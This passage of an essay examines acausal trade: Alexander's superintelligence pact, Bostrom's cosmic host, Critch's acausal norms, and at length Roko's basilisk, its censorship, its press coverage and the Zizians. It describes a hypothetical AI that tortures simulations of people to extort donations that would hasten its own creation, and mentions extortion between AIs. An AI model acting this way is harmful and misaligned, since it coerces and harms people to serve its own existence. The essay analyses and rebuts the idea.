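The fifth step sounds plausible as long as each member's share depends on its strength, but the sixth step changes that condition. Suppose two superintelligences have 90 and 10 units of resources, and cooperation raises the total value from 100 to 120. (These numbers are illustrative, not Alexander's.) The last column gives the average utility for agents whose utility is the square root of what they get.

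| Arrangement | Strong one gets | Weak one gets | Average | Average utility (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 90 | 10 | 50 | 6.32 |
| Shares by strength | 108 | 12 | 60 | 6.93 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 60 | 7.75 |

Both agents benefit from sharing by strength. With equal shares, the strong agent gets 30 units less than it would have had on its own, so it will not join unless it chooses as if it did not know how strong it was. Even then, it may have no reason to prefer equal shares, because an agent that values every unit equally expects 60 units from either way of sharing. Only an agent with diminishing returns, such as the square-root agent, would choose equal shares.

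It is also unclear what the strong superintelligence is supposed to be ignorant of. In the counterfactual mugging, the coin really could have landed the other way. But according to Issawiki, some superintelligences may never have had a chance of being strong, perhaps because their values are too complicated. If so, the strong one has no reason to insure itself against having been one of them. According to the same page, Wei Dai and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew opposite conclusions from veil-of-ignorance reasoning. Dai took it as a reason to care less about how much of the universe humanity eventually uses, and Karnofsky as a reason to give more weight to the long-term future.

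Some superintelligences might prefer a smaller pact. In the discussion with Nesov, Dai brought up the "core" from cooperative game theory. An agreement is in the core if no member or group of members could do better by leaving and acting on their own. Equal shares fail this test in the example above, because the strong member would do better alone. A reader called bobzymandias imagined a superintelligence, built by baby-eating aliens, that cares more about baby-eating in its own universe than in others. The universal pact would offer it a bad deal, so it would form a rival pact with others who could tolerate its tastes. People who lived by that pact's values would wake after death in a world of baby-eaters. "Thus hell and the devil," the reader concluded. The reader meltedcheesefondue, who called simulation capture "my idea" and so was presumably Armstrong, also thought there could be several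 separate trade networks, with humanity in only one of them.

### Total utility and the moral law

To maximize total utility, the superentity must add up the utilities of different minds. The reader Said Achmiz objected that this makes no sense under the standard definition of utility, from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Under that definition, utilities only represent an agent's preferences, and multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand does not change what it would choose.

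Rescaling a member's utilities doesn't change its preferences, but it can change which outcome has the highest total. Suppose a ton of matter can support one happy life or make 1,000 paperclips. One member assigns a utility of 1 to each life and another assigns 1 to each paperclip. The total is highest if all the matter becomes paperclips. If the first member assigns 1,000,000 to each life instead, the total is highest if there are no paperclips at all. Either way, one member gets nothing and would have been better off outside the pact. So the seventh step conflicts with the fifth, because not everybody has a selfish reason to join a pact that simply maximizes the sum.

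Some methods of compromise, such as Nash bargaining, do not depend on these arbitrary scales. In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have had without a deal. In the earlier example, the strong member would get 100 and the weak one 20, because each gains 10. This solves Achmiz's problem, but it favors whoever would have more without a deal, and is hardly the utilitarian moral law.

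Kokotajlo made a similar point about power. Hardly any ethical theory gives people's interests more weight because they are powerful. Weighting by power may be the best way to avoid a war, but the result is "still worse than heaven". Equal weights would solve this problem if the strong accepted them, but would raise the question of who counts. Issawiki notes that if every individual counts, species that breed more will get a larger share. If only one superintelligence per universe counts, the result is not utilitarian.

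Gerdes objected that even a perfect compromise between goals is different from maximizing well-being, since the pact would help a being torture itself if that were its goal. Another reader, Andrew Hunter, joked that a God made partly of paperclip maximizers would have strange, arbitrary rules, such as a ban on mixing fabrics. Kokotajlo replied that God might be made *mostly* of such maximizers, depending on how often civilizations fail to give their AIs the right values. According to the Issawiki page, it is plausible that a single dominant law will emerge, but most of it will probably look alien to humans.

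In the comments, Alexander conceded that he could not think of any way for God to communicate His actual values to our universe, and that it would be a coincidence if we were right about them. This damages his conclusion more than most of the objections do. He had reassured readers in the essay that the superentity asks people only to be good, but if they cannot know what it wants, they cannot deliberately earn its rewards. The reader Ben Thompson turned this into a dialogue in which a mortal contacts the superentity through a simulator and asks what its values are. The superentity replies that it cannot say, because the mortal is only talking to a crude simulation of it.

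### Rewards after death

Alexander gives three reasons why the superentity would care about mortals. Altruistic species will have created some of its members and passed on their values. Mortals may one day build another member that wants its creators treated well, as Older Brother does in the story. Mortals can also trade with the superentity themselves by doing what it wants in places it cannot reach.

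The superentity's side of the trade is to provide an afterlife. As a person dies, it simulates a thousand copies of that person's mind and then changes the simulation as it sees fit. If a mind is spread evenly over its copies, about 99.9% of the person is in the simulation just before death, and afterwards the person exists only there.

Commenters disagreed most about whether copying a mind moves the person. Alexander argued that only patterns of information can be conscious, since he is still the same person even though his body is made of different atoms than it was a few years ago. If so, an exact copy of him on the Moon is also him, which he thought no stranger than saying that he is the person who will exist a second from now. Huzuruth disagreed, arguing that torturing a billion simulations of someone would not cause that person any pain. RavenclawPrefect compared a person to France.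 "France" is a useful name for a region, but if someone redrew the borders, there would be no deep fact about how much of the old France was in each new country. Similarly, there may be no fact about how much of a person is in a simulation.

The counting is also hard to defend. The reader Jedediah imagined slicing a computer so that every slice kept running the same simulation. It seems odd that slicing the computer should move more of somebody's mind into it. But Alexander may not need the counting. FeepingCreature argued that people who care about existing in the future should care about a simulated successor even if there is no fact about what fraction of them is in it. A single copy could then be enough for an afterlife, though this argument would not persuade Huzuruth.

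Dacyn, another reader, pointed out that Tegmark's universes share no common clock, so nothing in one universe can happen "exactly as" someone dies in another. The superentity could instead start its simulation from the person's state at death. But Issawiki notes that the superentity would first have to simulate the person's whole life to learn that state. If the simulated life is conscious, a copy of the person must go through all the suffering in that life before the superentity can offer a reward.

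### The cosmic host and acausal norms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since defended an idea similar to Alexander's superentity, but more cautious. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligences, people running simulations, or gods. They could coordinate by modeling one another, and could influence places they cannot reach by making their actions elsewhere depend on how the inhabitants of those places behave.

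Bostrom does not assume that the host has merged into one mind or that its members count equally. He lists several ways it might distribute votes, including one per person, one per civilization and one per joule of available energy, and says humans should not insist on whichever seems fairest to them. He recommends humility and wants any superintelligence that humans build to respect the host's norms. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), by a religious transhumanist, goes further and takes Bostrom's paper as support for the writer's long-held view that it is incoherent to expect a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists.

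Andrew Critch's "Acausal normalcy" (2023) also begins with trade between civilizations that cannot reach each other and ends with something like morality, but the civilizations don't merge into one mind. Critch thinks written arguments and proofs would take far fewer resources than nested simulations. He also thinks trading with one partner at a time is inefficient, and that a civilization would do better to work out what many others value and provide that, so that all of them reward it at once. Civilizations would also influence which norms the rest adopt, for example by refusing to take part in some kinds of trade.

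Critch thinks norms about respecting boundaries are the most likely to be widespread. For example, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, just as guests should get consent before entering a home. He sees moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt to discover such norms. One commenter asked why civilizations would not merge their utility functions, as in Alexander's pact. Critch replied that merging is risky, because a partner might have modified itself to have hugely exaggerated preferences to exploit the merger. The parties would also have to decide whether to add their utilities or multiply them. They would therefore need some norms for dealing with each other before they could merge.

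Another commenter agreed that considering many civilizations together makes sense, but found little mathematical support for making boundaries central. This commenter also warned that human morality may be a poor guide to norms elsewhere, since for all anyone knows, most civilizations hate logarithmic spirals. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms, whereas Alexander's argument requires every sane superintelligence to join the pact.

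## Roko's basilisk and how the press linked acausal ideas to rationalists

Alexander's superentity mostly offers rewards, but the much better known Roko's basilisk is about an AI that punishes. Roko Mijic posted the idea on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was a respected contributor and an intern at Yudkowsky's research organization, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The title's "altruists" were people who gave money to prevent existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. Their burden was how to give everything they could without feeling guilty about neglecting their loved ones.

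### What Roko argued

The AI in Roko's post was supposed to be a good one. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roko argued that even this AI might torture people:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence that pursues extrapolated volition.
2. It would rather have existed sooner, because some 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved them.
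3. It follows something like timeless decision theory, so it will carry out a threat even when doing so no longer achieves anything.
4. Some people alive today can foresee this, and will give more money if they expect to be punished for holding back.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to punish those who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them.

Roko added that the AI would be especially likely to punish people who had thought about the argument, because the threat could influence only them. If they had already died, it could punish simulations of them. That would threaten only people who regard a simulation's pain as their own, a view that Alexander's afterlife also requires.

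Roko thought the institute should change its plans so that the AI could not use "negative incentives" on donors. He did not conclude that people should donate. When a commenter pointed out that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

For donors who were already worried, Roko suggested buying a lottery ticket and committing to give away any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and donate the money. It is hard to see why the AI would accept this, because if a $1 ticket pays out 50 cents on average, donating the dollar directly would raise more for the AI's cause.

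### How a threat differs from a trade

The question post *Is acausal extortion possible?* defines acausal extortion as one agent using a negative incentive to influence another. The illustrative numbers below, which are not Roko's, show why this is not a trade.

| What happens | Donor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has no policy of punishing, and the donor keeps the money | 0 | 0 |
| The donor gives because of the threat | −10 | +10 |
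| The donor refuses and the AI punishes | −100 | −1 |
| The donor refuses and the AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |

T and S, the agents who wanted time and space, both expected to gain from their bargain, whereas the donor gains nothing and would have been better off if the AI had never thought of making threats. Ignorance also protects the donor, because threatening someone who never thinks about the AI cannot raise any money. T, by contrast, would miss a beneficial trade if it never thought about S.

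With these numbers, the AI benefits from a policy of punishing if more than 1 in 11 of the people it covers give in. The donor is better off giving in if refusing would bring more than a 10% chance of punishment. A worse punishment lowers that threshold, and eternal torture would lower it almost to zero. This is why many writers compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of hell outweighs anything one gives up by believing.

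### Objections and replies

9-tsiak's objection to Older Brother, that the AI has no motive to carry out its threat once it exists, also applies here. Roko's third step is meant to answer this objection, since an AI that keeps promises even at a loss to itself might also carry out threats at a loss.

Yudkowsky raised a more serious difficulty on Reddit in 2014. The AI gets its ten units if the donor believes the threat, whether or not it would carry it out, so it does best by bluffing. It has a reason to follow through only if the donor can tell a bluffing AI from a sincere one. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. This seems right to me by the argument's own logic, because someone with only a vague picture of a vengeful machine would have the same picture whatever the machine later did.

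Yudkowsky's other answer, in his first response to the post, was to accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. Blackmailers gain nothing from threats if nobody gives in. Schwarz objected to a similar policy, arguing that refusing comes too late for someone already facing a blackmailer. But no AI has yet sent Roko's readers a demand, so they can still decide whether a future AI looking back will find people who give in to threats.

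One person's refusal may not be enough if the AI has to treat everyone alike. Roko imagined it punishing perhaps the least generous half of donors. If the threat had persuaded the other half to give, the policy would be worth 4.5 units per donor to the AI, even after subtracting what it lost by punishing people. However, an AI that could tell donors apart would gain nothing by threatening those who were going to refuse. It would threaten only the others, who would donate, so it would have nobody to punish.

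Nobody has formally proved that agents who can trade acausally will always resist blackmail, and Yudkowsky said in 2010 that the theory still needed work. LessWrong commenters have pointed out that other people's good sense does not protect someone who is determined to become a target. Another worry is that frightened people might build the AI because they expect others to build it. One commenter replied that they would first have to agree to build this particular menacing AI rather than any other kind.

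### Readers who stay worried

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) because about once a month a new user turned up worried about the basilisk. Other users would explain why it didn't work, and the newcomer would ask about some case they hadn't covered. Arnold thought many of these people were in an anxiety loop that further explanation prolonged.

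Arnold argues that making a specific deal with a future AI would require simulating it in detail, and that a human "vaguely imagining" one does not count. He also argues that if thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, people shouldn't do it, and if it isn't, worrying is a waste of time. This leaves out a possibility on his own list, that extortion is likely and people can do something practical to prevent it. His second argument therefore depends on his first, that such threats don't work on humans.

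Most of Arnold's advice is practical. He recommends sleep, exercise and asking a friend for one or two serious conversations. He guesses that depression or anxiety needing treatment is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. He admits that he has never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, but he knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and get on with their lives.

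A commenter on Arnold's essay agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably fails, but worried about what would happen once advanced AI existed. Arnold's reassurance depends on the limits of human minds, so it would not apply to extortion between AIs.

### How a ban made the basilisk famous

Yudkowsky responded to the post by calling Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject for about five years. According to the *Roko's basilisk* page on RationalWiki, a wiki often critical of LessWrong, he deleted the post within four hours. Yudkowsky wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

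Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko was right. He was shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed could get people tortured, and he feared that some unknown variant might work. He called his outburst foolish and the deletion a huge mistake.

One user responded to the ban with ordinary blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post. The emails were meant to make some harmful regulation, and so a catastrophe, slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in. Roko left the forum, deleted his posts and later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

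A commenter compared the idea to the deadly image in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", and in early 2011 another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk". Because LessWrong's members could not discuss it on their own site, outsiders got most of their information from RationalWiki.

The idea then spread through popular culture. The musician Grimes played a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood". In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, found that Grimes had already used it, and contacted her. The two became a couple. Publicity for her later song "We Appreciate Power" included a joke that future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of anyone who listened. "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, also refers to the basilisk.

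The anthropologist Beth Singler took the resemblance to religion more seriously. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), she treats expectations about a future superintelligence as "implicit religion", meaning commitments that take a religious form in a secular setting. She sees a tension between rationalists' open atheism and their return to religious stories. The comparison with Pascal is limited, however, because Roko's AI has a reason to punish only because people predict it, while the existence of Pascal's God doesn't depend on what the gambler thinks.

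### What the press changed

The most influential press account, David Auerbach's *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time* (Slate, 2014), explains prediction through Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Auerbach then suggests that you might be inside the predictor's simulation, and so might be inside the basilisk's. Roko had not used this argument. It comes from Armstrong's boxed AI, which Alexander used for simulation capture.

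Auerbach also turned Roko's benevolent AI into a "somewhat malevolent" one that demands help. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, responded to this and other accounts in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). He complained that Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" without asking how many believed the argument, which commenters had promptly rejected.

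Roko had claimed that if people built a certain AI, it would punish those who had not helped. Bensinger also pointed out that Roko took this as a reason not to build the AI, but others mistakenly reported it as a reason to help. Bensinger found no example of anyone using the argument to raise money, and thought websites had copied the claim from one another. He put much of the blame on the ban, which had stopped LessWrong's users from correcting the story.

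The Conversation published another popular version in 2018, when Musk and Grimes were in the news. The table compares three accounts with the original.

| Account | Explains prediction? | Says readers rejected the argument? | What Roko wanted | Mentions trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auerbach | Yes, through Newcomb's problem | No; he says some members believe all the premises | Presents a choice between helping an evil AI and suffering | Only as "this sort of trade" |
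| The Conversation | Briefly, through Newcomb's problem | No | Presents a choice between helping and punishment | No |
| RationalWiki | Yes, at length | Only that LessWrong does not advocate it | Suggests support for AI projects, but later notes his criticism of Yudkowsky's plan | Yes, and compares it to prayer |

Some popular writers made the AI evil, but the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes it as benevolent. The post explains that the argument needs at least four premises that are nearly unique to LessWrong, though its author was unsure how seriously the forum had taken the argument.

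The critics have a reasonable case even if Bensinger is right about the facts. RationalWiki accepts that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the basilisk but argues that they promoted almost all of its premises, including timeless decision theory and the view that a copy of you is you. Some readers were distressed even though they thought the argument was silly, and some tried to work out how to erase the evidence a future AI would need to reconstruct them. It is unclear how many people were hurt, and the writer Gwern, a longtime LessWrong user, thought that only a few took the basilisk very seriously.

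### Coverage of the Zizians

The press returned to the subject in 2025 because of the Zizians, a loose group of vegan, anarchist transhumanists around the blogger Ziz LaSota. That January, a US border agent and one of two suspects died in a shoot-out in Vermont. Read (2025) reported in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* that both suspects seemed to have become involved with LaSota, and described the group as "implicated in at least six murders". The Browser's *Rationalist Life* more cautiously linked it to six violent deaths. Both figures refer to deaths that writers connected with the group, not to convictions.

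Christopher Beam (2025) reported in The New York Times in July that LaSota and followers were in jail and that rationalists were asking whether their ideas had played a role. He quoted LaSota's blog, which described coming to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead a coalition of all unfriendly AIs to torture LaSota until the end of the universe. In Roko's version, a friendly AI punished people for doing too little. Someone who believed both threats would expect torture either way, which is another reason not to base decisions on such threats.

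Beam also quoted Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organization. She blamed the belief that AI will bring either utopia or extinction, which she thought was already partway to a doomsday cult. Her explanation does not depend on acausal reasoning. Read put more weight on a habit of working through abstract thought experiments and then trying to live by the results, however ridiculous they seem.

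Ozy Brennan, a writer from the community, made the strongest claim about decision theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan attributes the violence to "an obscure version of decision theory" under which the group should always escalate when threatened, in a passage quoted by The Ruffian. *The Zizians*, a pseudonymous warning about the group by Mojave, also lists functional decision theory and the basilisk among its beliefs. But it also describes unusual sleep practices, loaded language and cutting members off from people who might have supported them, so it is hard to say how much the theory contributed. Longreads called the story "an explanatory minefield" when recommending Evan Ratliff's long article on the group in Wired.

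If Brennan is right about what the group believed, the group misapplied the theory. A policy of defying threats deters only people who predict it, so escalating against anyone else gains nothing and may get someone killed. One LessWrong commenter, citing the Zizians as an example, argued that people who think these theories require ordinary humans to behave radically differently have usually misunderstood them.

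Critics have also used the basilisk against warnings about AI in general. The review *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* cites it in criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and calls the basilisk an unhinged "belief" from Yudkowsky's website. On LessWrong, an April 2026 post titled "Roko's Basilisk may work on humans" had a score of −8.
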